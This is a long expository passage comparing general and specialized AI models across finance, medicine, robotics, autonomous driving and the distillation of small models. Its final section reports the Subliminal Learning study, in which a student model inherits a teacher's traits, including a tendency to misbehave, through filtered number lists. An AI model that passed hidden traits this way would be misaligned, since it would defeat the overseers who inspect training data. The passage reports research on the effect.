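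GPT-4 came out the same month as BloombergGPT. Xianzhi Li, Samuel Chan and colleagues compared the two in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023), using Bloomberg's published scores. On questions that require several steps of arithmetic on a company's accounts, GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly and BloombergGPT 43%. GPT-4 was also better at classifying headlines and judging sentiment. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people and companies, but a far simpler statistical model trained on labeled financial documents did better than both.

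Scale confounds this comparison, because GPT-4 took roughly a hundred times as much computation to train as BloombergGPT, by outside estimates. A BloombergGPT of GPT-4's size might have outperformed it, but Bloomberg would have had to pay for it alone. The result is therefore more relevant to Barnett's argument from shared costs than to whether financial text is useful for training.

In medicine, the models compared differ less in scale. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model tuned for medicine, scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft then tested how well GPT-4 could do with prompting alone, in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023). For each question, their software found similar solved questions and added them to the prompt, along with reasoning GPT-4 had written for them. GPT-4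 answered each question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the software used the most common answer. GPT-4 scored 90.2%, making about a quarter fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2. A year later, OpenAI's o1-preview reached 96% without the elaborate prompt.

Daniel Jeong and colleagues removed the difference in base models in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) by comparing publicly available medical models with the general models they were built from. They chose the best prompt for each model separately. With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical version of a language model was better in 12% of comparisons and worse in 38%. The rest were statistical ties. Earlier studies that reported improvement had often used a prompt that suited the medical model.

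The choice of training material may explain much of why tuning helped Cohere's translator and not these medical models. Developers trained many of the medical models on more medical papers, but the base model's training data probably already included plenty of those. Cohere's team found that an early version of its model translated over 90% of the available documents without a major error, so it discarded the easy ones and trained on those the model got wrong. The medical tests are also mostly exams, and special training may help much more with reading X-rays from one hospital's machines than with answering multiple-choice questions.

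### Mathematics and proteins

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together earned a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. AlphaProof worked in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. A language model proposed steps, Lean rejected the invalid ones, and training in the style of AlphaZero rewarded steps that led to a finished proof. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

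The general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind that reached gold the following year read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contest's time limit. Each solved five of the six problems. Google DeepMind did specialize its model somewhat, by giving it a collection of good solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems, but the same kind of model could also write software or summarize a lease.

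By late 2026, general models had moved from contest problems to research. On December 2, Anthropic posted a short paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, an old question about linear operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Proof checkers accepted a formal version. Formal checking guided AlphaProof's search at every step, whereas here it confirmed an argument that a model had already found. Specialized proof checkers are still useful, but an AI no longer has to learn mathematics inside one.

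General models have made less progress on their own in protein design. The usual specialized method uses a separate network for each step. One proposes a shape that should fit against the target molecule, another finds a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape, and a third predicts the folded structure so that researchers can discard bad candidates. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general GPT-6 models could do much of the design through reasoning and code. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding for all five targets, and about 11% of the designs bound.

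Specialized models still helped supply sequences and choose which candidates to test. The 11% success rate is also hard to judge, because success depends so much on the target. BindCraft, a specialized method that Martin Pacesa and colleagues published in 2025, had success rates from 10% to 100%, depending on the target. A fair comparison would give both approaches the same targets and the same number of laboratory tests. For now, the result is better evidence for Drexler's 2023 forecast of versatile models that coordinate others than for the idea that general models have made specialized ones unnecessary.

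### Why decision trees did well on tables

Much of the machine learning that companies rely on predicts one column of a table from the others, such as whether a borrower will repay. For most of the past decade, the best method for this was usually gradient boosting, implemented in programs such as XGBoost and LightGBM.

A decision tree sorts the rows of a table with a series of yes-or-no questions. Take the online shop again, and suppose it wants to predict delivery times. A tree might ask whether the parcel is going abroad, then whether it weighs more than five kilograms. Gradient boosting builds hundreds of small trees in sequence, and fits each to the errors that remain:

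*F*<sub>*m*</sub>(*x*) = *F*<sub>*m*−1</sub>(*x*) + *ηh*<sub>*m*</sub>(*x*)

Here *F*<sub>*m*</sub> is the prediction after *m* trees, *h*<sub>*m*</sub> is the newest tree, and *η* is a small number that limits each tree's effect. If the average delivery takes four days, the first prediction is four for every parcel. Parcels going abroad take nine days, so the error for them is five. With *η* at 0.1, a tree that separates these parcels from the rest raises their prediction to 4.5 days, and the next raises it to 4.95. Their predictions approach nine in small steps, while other trees correct for factors such as weight and holidays.

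Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux investigated why tree-based models beat neural networks in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (2022). They used 45 datasets, mostly with around 10,000 rows. Tables contain sharp thresholds, such as a shipping rule that changes at exactly five kilograms, and neural networks tend to smooth these over. Tables also contain many useless columns, which a tree can ignore by never using them. Finally, each column has its own meaning, but an ordinary network starts by mixing the columns and has to learn to separate them again.

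Pretraining also seemed unlikely to help much with tables. A language model can learn French from one website and use it on another, but a bank's table of loans has almost nothing in common with a hospital's table of blood tests.

*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), by Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues, describes the second version of TabPFN. Their software generates millions of artificial tables, each from a randomly chosen set of causes and effects, and hides some of the answers. A transformer learns to predict the hidden answers from the rest of each table. Because this training uses no real data, the model learns how to infer a pattern from a table rather than facts about loans or blood. A user can then give it a new table that includes the known answers, and it predicts the unknown ones without any change to its weights, much as a language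 model picks up a task from examples in a prompt.

On classification tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN in 2.8 seconds beat a combination of the strongest earlier methods that had been given four hours of tuning. A version from November 2025 handles up to 50,000 rows. But many company tables have millions of rows, which boosted trees can process easily.

For the benchmark *TabArena* (2025), Nick Erickson, Lennart Purucker and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51. They rejected the others often because they were outdated or unrealistic. Foundation models were best on the smaller tables. Ordinary neural networks had caught up with boosted trees, provided the researchers gave them enough computing time and averaged several of them. Boosted trees were still strong, and combinations of different methods did better than any single method.

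General language models can also do this work by writing the code that trains the tree-based models. OpenAI tested this in 2024 on 75 past contests from the data science site Kaggle, and its best agent earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of them. Later agents have done considerably better. This is very close to the second layer of Drexler's 2019 scheme, which trains new services on demand, except that here a general language model does the training.

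### Recommendations, payments and weather

An online advertising system has to estimate the value of every ad it might show. Suppose one advertiser bids $2 per click and the user has a 1% chance of clicking, while another bids 50 cents and the chance is 5%. The second ad is worth more, at 2.5 cents compared with 2. The system makes such comparisons for a very large number of ads in a fraction of a second, and small errors in the probabilities cost money. A chatbot is too slow and expensive for this, and it doesn't have data on what the user clicked on yesterday.

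The companies in this business have started to build their own foundation models, trained on users' actions instead of words. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), Jiaqi Zhai and colleagues at Meta treat a user's history of views and clicks as a sequence and train a network to predict what comes next. The largest version had 1.5 trillion parameters and improved results by 12.4% in tests on live users. Meta has since built a foundation model for advertising, which it says increased purchases and other desired actions from Instagram ads by 5% in one quarter of 2025.

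Netflix explained its reasons in a 2025 engineering article. It had many specialized models, such as ones for "Continue Watching" and "Today's Top Picks". They cost more and more to maintain, and improvements to one were hard to transfer to the others even though they used much the same data. So Netflix trained one large model on its members' viewing histories for the specialized models to draw on. This is Barnett's reasoning applied within a single company.

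Fraud detection is going the same way. Stripe used boosted trees together with a neural network for years, then dropped the trees because they were slow to retrain. In 2025 it announced a foundation model trained on tens of billions of payments. In "card-testing" attacks, criminals try out stolen card numbers with small purchases. Stripe says its detection rate for these attacks on large businesses rose from 59% to 97%. Outsiders can't check that figure, and card testing is the type of fraud where a model that looks at long sequences of payments should help most.

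Weather forecasting shows both tendencies. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on 39 years of weather records, produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute. It was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. The European weather center has run its own learned model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. Microsoft's Aurora is more general than GraphCast, though still specialized compared with GPT-6. Its developers pretrained it on more than a million hours of weather and climate data, then fine-tuned it separately for air pollution, ocean waves, tropical storm tracks and high-resolution weather.

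### Forecasting in finance

Large pretrained models do worse in markets. Risk.net's *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters*, from 2025, cites researchers at the universities of Virginia and Washington who removed the language models from forecasting systems built around them and found that the systems forecast just as well. Scrambling the order of the data hurt the systems with language models no more than it hurt other models, so the language models didn't seem to be especially good at handling sequences.

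Alexander Denev, co-founder of the forecasting firm Turnleaf Analytics, compared his firm's simple inflation models with ChatGPT and with pretrained forecasting models from Google and Amazon. He reports that the large models' errors were "very large". He sells the competing product, but his explanations make sense. Markets can change overnight, for example after a new tariff, and a model with few parameters needs little new data to adjust.

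Language models are also hard to test on past events. An analyst might test a forecasting method by pretending it is 2019 and asking for a prediction of 2020, but a language model has already read about 2020. Researchers could train a series of models whose data each ends at a different date, but only small models are cheap enough to train this way. Jeff Shen of BlackRock likens this to stopping the model's education at high school, which removes most of the reason for using it. BlackRock has put more effort into models that update continuously as data arrives. It also measures how much today's markets differ from past periods across 300 variables to decide how much the models should change.

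Inflation may be an unusually bad case for pretrained models. When Amazon researchers tested their Chronos models on 42 datasets in 2024, the models did about as well on unfamiliar series as methods trained on those series. Electricity demand, for example, repeats daily and weekly, so a model trained on thousands of such patterns can apply what it learned to a new series.

### What surveys of deployed systems can show

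There is no good census of the AI systems in use. In a 2024 survey of nearly 120 British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, foundation models made up 17% of reported AI uses. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration's list of authorized devices that use AI passed 1,200 entries in 2025. About three-quarters were for radiology, and most do one thing, such as flagging a possible stroke on a scan.

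Both counts show that narrow systems were still common well after ChatGPT appeared, but not that they were better. A bank may keep an old credit model because its regulator has approved it and replacing it would take two years. The FDA's list includes devices that companies may sell, whether or not hospitals use them, and a device usually takes years to go from design to approval.

Counting uses also hides how much they differ in scale. A fraud model that checks every card payment at a large bank counts the same as a chatbot that a dozen employees tried. A survey of this kind would also miss cases where general and specialized models work together, such as when an employee asks a general assistant for next month's expected defaults and the assistant runs the bank's old boosted-tree model to get the answer.

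## General models for robots and vehicles

Predicting text can teach a model chemistry and ancient Greek, but it does little to train Drexler's tennis-playing robots. To build general models for robots, developers had to represent movement in a form a network can predict, and then find enough recordings of it.

### One network for games, captions and a robot arm

In 2022, DeepMind built Gato, a single network that plays Atari games, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a real robot arm. Gato predicts the next token in a sequence, as a language model does, but its tokens can stand for much more than text (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022, *A Generalist Agent*).

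Text uses the token numbers from 0 to 31,999. The software cuts images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and a button press in a game is already a whole number. If a quantity is continuous, such as the torque on a joint, the software maps it to the range from −1 to 1, splits that range into 1,024 equal bins and adds 32,000 to the bin number, so a torque of zero becomes token 32,512. One moment of block stacking is then a row of tokens for the camera images, the arm's position and the command it received, and the next moment continues the same row.

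Gato, a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, learned to predict the text and commands in these rows, but not the images. To make it stack blocks, the researchers prompted it with a recorded demonstration, followed by the current camera images. Gato produced a command one token at a time, the arm moved, and the new images joined the sequence.

Gato trained on 604 tasks. On a scale where 0 is random behavior and 100 is a specialist's performance, it scored above 50 on more than 450 of them, or about three-quarters. Half of expert performance is a modest standard. The researchers had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot arm in real time, and at that size its broad training weakened its performance on Atari games. It reached the average human score on 23 games, while a network of the same size that trained only on Atari beat that score on 44.

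Gato didn't establish that learning one task helps much with a different one. The researchers held four tasks out of pretraining, then fine-tuned a smaller version of Gato on each. On two simulated control tasks, pretraining on all the remaining data worked best, but pretraining on only images and text didn't help with one and hurt performance on the other. On a navigation task, pretraining on data from similar tasks was enough. On the Atari game Boxing, a network with no pretraining beat all the pretrained ones.

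Gato did better with a robot arm. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, it succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. But Gato had already been trained on many thousands of recordings of red blocks being stacked on blue ones, so this was transfer between two very similar tasks.

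### Borrowing knowledge from the web

A vision-language-action model takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Google introduced the term with RT-2 in July 2023. RT-2 started from PaLM-E, a 12-billion-parameter model that could process text and images. PaLM-E could write commands such as "move the blue block to the left", but a second, smaller model had to turn them into motion. The RT-2 team removed the smaller model and trained PaLM-E to write the motor commands itself (Lee, 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*).

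A typical command was "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". The first number signaled whether to continue, the next three gave the gripper's target position, the next three gave its angle, and the last set how far to open it. The robot moved a few inches, sent a new image and received a new command. This cycle could repeat dozens of times in one task.

Google collected the training data in three test kitchens, where people steered 13 robots through more than 130,000 demonstrations over 17 months. The demonstrations didn't include celebrities, but when researchers put a can of Coke near three framed photographs and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift, it did. It had learned her name and face from web data and the motion from the demonstrations. The method is limited because photographs and text contain no motor commands, so they can't teach the robot new motions.

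Robotics labs had usually trained a separate model for every application, every robot and sometimes every room, much as the 2019 services picture would suggest. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) tested whether different robots could share a model. They pooled 60 datasets from 34 labs, with more than a million recorded movements by 22 types of robot, and trained versions of RT-2 and its smaller predecessor, RT-1, on data from nine robot arms. They did little to standardize the data across arms, so camera positions varied and the same seven-number command could move two arms quite differently.

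The shared models still did better overall than models trained only on data from the robot under test. The smaller shared model helped most where labs had little data of their own, succeeding about 50% more often on average than the labs' own methods. Where a lab had plenty of data, it did worse than a model trained on that data alone, and only the much larger RT-2 version avoided this drop.

### From tokens to continuous movement

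Writing out every command as text is slow, so newer models usually generate a short stretch of movement all at once, often with a method called flow matching. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes one such model, which the startup Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. In it, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model reads the instruction and the camera images, and an 860-million-parameter "action expert" produces the movement.

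Suppose half the people who demonstrated a task reached around the left side of a cup and half around the right. A network trained to output the average would push the robot's hand into the cup. In flow matching, the training software takes a recorded movement *a* and random noise *ε* and mixes them:

*x* = *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*

Here *τ* is a number between 0 and 1. The network receives *x* along with the camera images and learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise toward the recorded movement. In use, it starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves in the direction it predicts, taking five steps in π0.7. Different starting noise can lead to the left or the right, but seldom to the middle. Each run produces 50 commands, or one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before a new batch replaces the rest.

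The prompt for π0.7 also specifies how fast and how well to do the task. People had scored the training recordings from 1 to 5, so the model could learn from clumsy attempts without imitating them when prompted for a 5. Without these scores, adding lower-quality recordings could make the model worse at folding laundry.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind divides the work between a reasoning model, which plans a task and tracks its progress, and a vision-language-action model, which moves the robot and can control the whole body of a walking humanoid. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu), the reasoning model can pass its instructions to any suitable action model. That interface fits Drexler's idea of defining a component by what it does, although both components are general.

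### Generalists against single-task policies

Physical Intelligence compared π0.7 with earlier policies (networks that choose a robot's movements) that it had tuned separately for making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. The general model roughly matched every specialist, and it was faster at building boxes and folding varied laundry. But π0.7 had trained on recordings of those specialists at work, and a version trained without recordings of robots working on their own did clearly worse. Gato had also learned mostly from specialist agents. This fits Drexler's suggestion that developers might build broad abilities by first training narrow ones fairly well, except that the narrow policies provide training data instead of becoming parts of the finished system.

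The most careful independent comparison is Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The researchers pretrained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, drawn from public data and more than 500 of their own tasks. They compared it with policies of the same design, each trained on one task. They ran 1,800 trials on real robots, usually 50 per task for each policy under each condition, and many more in simulation. The people running the trials did not know which policy was controlling the robot.

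For tasks in the training data, the general policy without fine-tuning was no better than the single-task policy in five of eight real-world comparisons and worse in the other three. The team later found an error in how it had scaled the training data, which may have contributed to these results. After fine-tuning, the general policy was clearly better than the single-task policy in two of three real tasks under normal conditions, but in only three of 16 simulated ones. When the researchers altered the simulated scenes, it was better in ten of 16. One fine-tuned policy failed badly at turning over a cup because the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts.

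Pretraining saved the most effort on new tasks. With 15% of the demonstrations for setting a breakfast table, the fine-tuned policy outperformed a single-task policy trained on all of them. Across five hard simulated tasks, it matched single-task performance with less than 30% of the data. If a task would otherwise take ten hours of demonstrations and pretraining saves seven, it takes about 243 tasks to make up the 1,700 hours, which is a lot for one factory but not for a company that supplies many.

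Simulated tests in 2026 differ on how much better general models perform than single-task ones. *HandsOn* (2026) reports that a single-task policy succeeded 9.9% of the time on 11 matched tasks for dexterous hands. Seven general models scored between 22.7% and 34.5%, and an eighth scored 9.3%. The better models also had more pretraining and were often much larger, so the result doesn't isolate the value of learning many tasks together. In *DexJoCo* (2026), Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 came first in 550 trials, but a network of only about 100 million parameters, trained from scratch, did nearly as well. Each task had 100 demonstrations, which may have made pretraining less important.

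General policies still have trouble in unfamiliar places. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, where it followed sequences of three to six instructions much more reliably than the company's earlier models. They report success rates often above 90% for tasks in the training data, and 60% to 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. In one of those combinations, the model folded a shirt with a larger pair of arms for which it had no laundry data. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced human operators who were also folding shirts with those arms for the first time.

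Even small changes in a robot's setting can affect how well a general policy works. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that these policies usually handle new lighting or backgrounds better than a moved camera or a different starting position. A customer who installs a robot in a new workshop may change all four at once.

### Waymo as a single-purpose service

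By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that through December 2025 they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo's service is as specialized as anything in Drexler's report, but the models behind it have become more general.

In 2024 Waymo's head of research still described a Waymo foundation model as an "opportunity", but Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) said that one model supported all the company's main systems. The model has a fast part that combines camera, laser and radar readings, and a slower vision-language part that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and then tuned on driving data. Both parts feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car.

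Waymo adapts this model into three large "teachers". One drives, one simulates traffic, and one, the Critic, looks for bad driving. The teachers are too big for everyday use, so Waymo uses distillation to train smaller models to reproduce what they do. The car runs a small model derived from the foundation model, with a similar internal structure.

The car also has a separate system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and can reject it, and it uses detailed maps as another source of information. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, warns about competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems. But Waymo's own checks are not fully independent of its foundation model, because the model's decoder also produces signals for checking paths, and the Driver and the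 Critic derive from the same model.

Drexler's description of a fleet of cars that pool their experience was a good forecast of how Waymo's cars learn. Waymo's Critic flags poor driving anywhere in the fleet, the company's software generates a better alternative, and the Driver trains on it. After tests in simulation, every car can receive the improvement. The fleet drives millions of miles a week. At two million miles a week, it would encounter an event that happens once every ten million miles about every five weeks, whereas someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take more than 800 years to cover that distance.

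Drexler's forecast about structure did less well. He headed one section with the claim that broad capabilities are "best built by composing well-focused competencies". Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the industry's earlier use of separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights, which became unmaintainable as systems grew. Waymo now prefers a few large models, which it calls "specialized foundation models".

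Waymo's vision-language component partly supports Drexler's idea that a car should get its understanding of people from a component that had learned about them elsewhere. If a vehicle is on fire beside a lane that is physically clear, the component can still signal that the car should take another route. But its broader knowledge comes from Gemini, a general model, and Waymo can train the component together with the rest of the driving system.

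### How far robotics lags behind language

Robotics is repeating the pattern seen in language, about three years later. Lee compares RT-2 with GPT-3. GPT-4 appeared 34 months after GPT-3 and soon matched or beat specialized models in finance and medicine with prompting alone. π0.7 appeared 33 months after RT-2 and matched its own company's specialized models without fine-tuning. The parallel is closer in timing than in substance, because outsiders tested GPT-4 against other companies' models, while π0.7's training depended on its company's specialized models.

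The shortage of data explains much of the delay. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from text that people had already written for other reasons, but people have to produce most robot demonstrations specifically for training. Some companies use recordings of people instead. Dyna Robotics (2026) says it pretrained a model on more than a million hours of first-person video. Such video is much cheaper to collect, but it doesn't contain the commands that would make a robot's hand do the same thing. Waymo collects data while it carries paying passengers, but a robot maker can't collect data from paid work until its robots are useful enough to sell.

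Physical Intelligence is trying to extend its models to more kinds of robots through its customers. In October, its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets other companies upload demonstrations, fine-tune its models and run them over the internet. Early users include makers of kitchen robots and autonomous heavy machinery. Drexler expected this business in 2023, with one general model adapted to many roles. However, most of these companies still need demonstrations from their own work, whereas a language-model customer might need only a prompt.

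Running the models remotely also makes robots depend on a network connection, and some of the early users had trouble with theirs. Delays matter more for robots and vehicles than for a chatbot, which can pause for a second before it answers. π0.7 was trained to tolerate delays of up to 240 milliseconds, which is acceptable for folding a shirt, but a car at 65 miles an hour travels about seven meters in that time. Waymo finds vision-language models too slow for direct control and too weak at judging space, so it leaves split-second decisions to faster parts of the system. For robots that can't depend on a connection, Google DeepMind offers a smaller model that runs on the robot itself. According to Parada, it can usually adapt to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples.

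Reliability is probably the hardest problem. A robot that succeeds at each task 90% of the time will complete ten in a row only about 35% of the time. If it succeeds at each task 99% of the time, that rises to about 90%. A language model's user can often discard a bad answer and ask again, but a robot can't undo dropping a glass. Home robots also face a wider range of situations than Waymo's cars, which needed detailed maps, a separate safety check and years of work on one task to become dependable.

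## Distilling general models into small task-specific ones

Waymo's cars run small models distilled from large "teacher" models, and distillation is common for language models too. An online shop could let a large model answer customers for a few months, then train a small model on the answers. The shop would then have roughly the kind of specialized system Drexler expected in 2019, except that a general model would have produced its training data.

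### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Suppose the shop wants to sort messages into refunds, deliveries and complaints. An ordinary training example gives only the right category, while a large model gives a probability for every category, and its probabilities for the wrong ones are informative too. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of an image classifier, which may assign a tiny probability to a BMW being a garbage truck but a far smaller one to its being a carrot. A small "student" model trained to reproduce these ratios also learns which things resemble each other.

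When the teacher is confident, the probabilities of wrong answers are so close to zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften them with a "temperature", *T*. The network gives each category a score *z*<sub>*i*</sub> and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*<sub>*i*</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z*<sub>*j*</sub>/*T*)

With scores of 6, 3 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. At a temperature of 3 they are 67%, 24% and 9%. The student produces its own probabilities *q*<sub>*i*</sub> at the same temperature, and training lowers

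*L* = −*T*² Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log *q*<sub>*i*</sub> − *λ* log *q*<sub>*c*</sub>

The first term rewards the student for matching the teacher. The second rewards it for giving a high probability to the correct category *c* at a temperature of 1, and usually works best with a small weight *λ*. Raising the temperature scales the first term's gradients by about 1/*T*², so the term is multiplied by *T*² to compensate. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

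Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained only on the correct labels, and 74 when it also learned from the large network's softened probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. After they corrected a single number in the smaller network, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test, although it had never seen one in training. The large network's probabilities for images of other digits had carried enough information about 3s.

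### Answers and reasoning as training data

For a language model, the categories are tokens, so the same loss works at each position in a text. But companies that sell access to closed models often return only the text, without the token probabilities, and two models may split text into different tokens. Fine-tuning the student on answers generated by the teacher is simpler.

The large model's answers can include its reasoning. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) had Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM explain its answers to questions such as how much more carpet a room needs. They then trained much smaller T5 models to produce both the answer and the explanation, with a separate loss for each. Once trained, the small model can give the answer alone, so the explanations add no computation when it is used. A 770-million-parameter T5 fine-tuned on 80% of one benchmark's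 available examples beat PaLM on that benchmark, though PaLM had only a few examples in its prompt. Drexler cited this early result, which fits his 2023 view that general models make specialized ones easier to build.

DeepSeek did the same with much longer reasoning in January 2025. Its 671-billion-parameter R1 model wrote solutions to a large set of problems. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepSeek kept the correct solutions and used them to fine-tune Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the Qwen models were trained on about 800,000 samples. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 92.8% of a standard set of 500 competition mathematics problems.

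*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that distillation worked better for small models than reinforcement learning alone. This is probably because a small model can imitate ways of reasoning that it would rarely discover by trial and error.

In a newer method, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token. The student gets corrections for its own mistakes, which may never appear in the teacher's answers.

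Developers often compress the student model further by storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 12 billion parameters takes up 24 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but 6 gigabytes at 4 bits.

### When a small model pays for itself

If distillation costs *d*, and the large and small models cost *g* and *m* per call, the small model pays for itself after

*d*/(*g* − *m*) calls.

Suppose distillation costs $50,000, a call to the large model costs $0.010 and a call to the small one costs $0.001. Each call to the small model then saves $0.009, so the savings cover the cost of distillation after about 5.6 million calls. A company that makes a million calls a day would break even in less than six days. The shop, with a thousand messages a day, would need about 15 years.

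Falling prices make this worse. The low end of Epoch AI's range is a ninefold price drop in one year. If the large model's price falls by that much and the small model's cost stays the same, the break-even point rises to 450 million calls. If both fall ninefold, it is 50 million.

If the small model also gets an extra 0.5% of answers wrong, and each error costs the shop a dollar, the errors add half a cent per call and raise the break-even to 12.5 million. If it gets an extra 1% wrong, the small model loses money on every call.

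### Small models inside agents

Small models suit agents because one task can involve dozens of model calls, many of them alike. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) argue that small models are powerful enough for most of these calls, better suited to them and cheaper. They define a small model as one that fits on a consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user's agent. In 2025, most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters met this definition.

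"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" points out that developers of AI agents write long prompts to confine a general model to a few of its skills. The surrounding software also expects answers in one exact format, which a small model can learn through fine-tuning. The paper estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. Agents would still use a large model for open conversation and difficult reasoning.

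In their procedure for replacing a large model, the developer first logs the agent's calls, except those used to communicate directly with the user. After collecting 10,000 to 100,000 examples, the developer removes personal data and uses software to group similar requests. The developer then picks a small model for each group and fine-tunes it on that group's examples, sometimes training it to imitate the large model's outputs. The process is repeated as the agent's work changes.

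NVIDIA's scheme closely resembles the one in section 39 of Drexler's 2019 report. But in Drexler's scheme a new specialist handles tasks that no existing service covers, whereas in NVIDIA's a general model already covers everything and specialists take over the busiest areas to save money. The general model does the work first and also produces the specialists' training data.

Belcak and colleagues estimate that small models could handle about 60% of the calls in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company; 40% in Open Operator, a workflow tool; and 70% in Cradle, which operates a computer through screenshots. They based these estimates on the kinds of calls each agent makes and did not run the agents with small models.

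The researchers work for NVIDIA, which has a financial interest in whether they are right. They recommend NVIDIA's own small models and its software for running them, and NVIDIA sells the graphics chips that would run such models on personal computers. But NVIDIA also earns a great deal from the data centers that run large models, so it would not necessarily gain if its researchers were right.

Some of their evidence is also weaker than it looks. They write that DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student model outperforms GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is true in mathematics. But on a test of graduate-level science, it scored 49%, slightly below GPT-4o and well below Claude.

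One objection Belcak and colleagues discuss is that a large model will understand language better than a small one of the same generation, however narrow the task. They reply that a developer can fine-tune the small model and let it reason for longer. But a developer can do both with the large model too, so the reply shows only that a small model may be good enough.

Another objection is that a large shared model stays busy with requests from many customers, while a specialist may sit idle. Proponents of specialists accept that this is a valid concern and say the answer depends on the case. If the specialist's hardware is idle 90% of the time, each call costs ten times as much as it would at full use, which would cancel the saving in the example above. They also concede that large models have a head start because companies have already invested heavily in running them.

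They promised to publish all the correspondence they received about the paper. As of January 2026, NVIDIA's page for it had one friendly letter and a note about a backlog. In the letter, Alexei Novikov said people increasingly present large reasoning models as an alternative to carefully arranged agent workflows. He also said one reason to prefer small models is that many banks can't send customers' data to an outside provider.

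In *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?*, Radovič, Canini and Pejović (2026) tested part of the claim on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. When models had to run the whole task, none with fewer than 5 billion parameters completed more than 5.9% of the standard tasks, and those below 2 billion completed none. A 12-billion-parameter model completed 73%, but it would need too much memory for most phones.

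They then had a larger model write a program for each task without seeing the user's data. Each time the program had to interpret something, such as an email, it could send a single question to a small model on the user's device. Programs written by the best of the larger models completed 45.8% of the tasks without a small model and 61.3% with a 2-billion-parameter one. The same larger model completed 81% when it read all the data and chose every step itself.

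This evidence supports using small models for narrow questions but not for planning. Radovič and colleagues did not test NVIDIA's full procedure, because they used general Qwen models without fine-tuning them for these jobs. A specialist model trained on thousands of logged calls might do better.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The shop's small model contains less knowledge than its teacher model and is probably worse at most other tasks. It can still learn things that nobody deliberately put in its training data.

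In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that a student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from training data that seems unrelated to them. They told the teacher that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student answered "owl" much more often than before the fine-tuning. Other traits, including a general tendency to misbehave, also passed to students, and the effect appeared with computer code and written reasoning as well as numbers. It mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different models.

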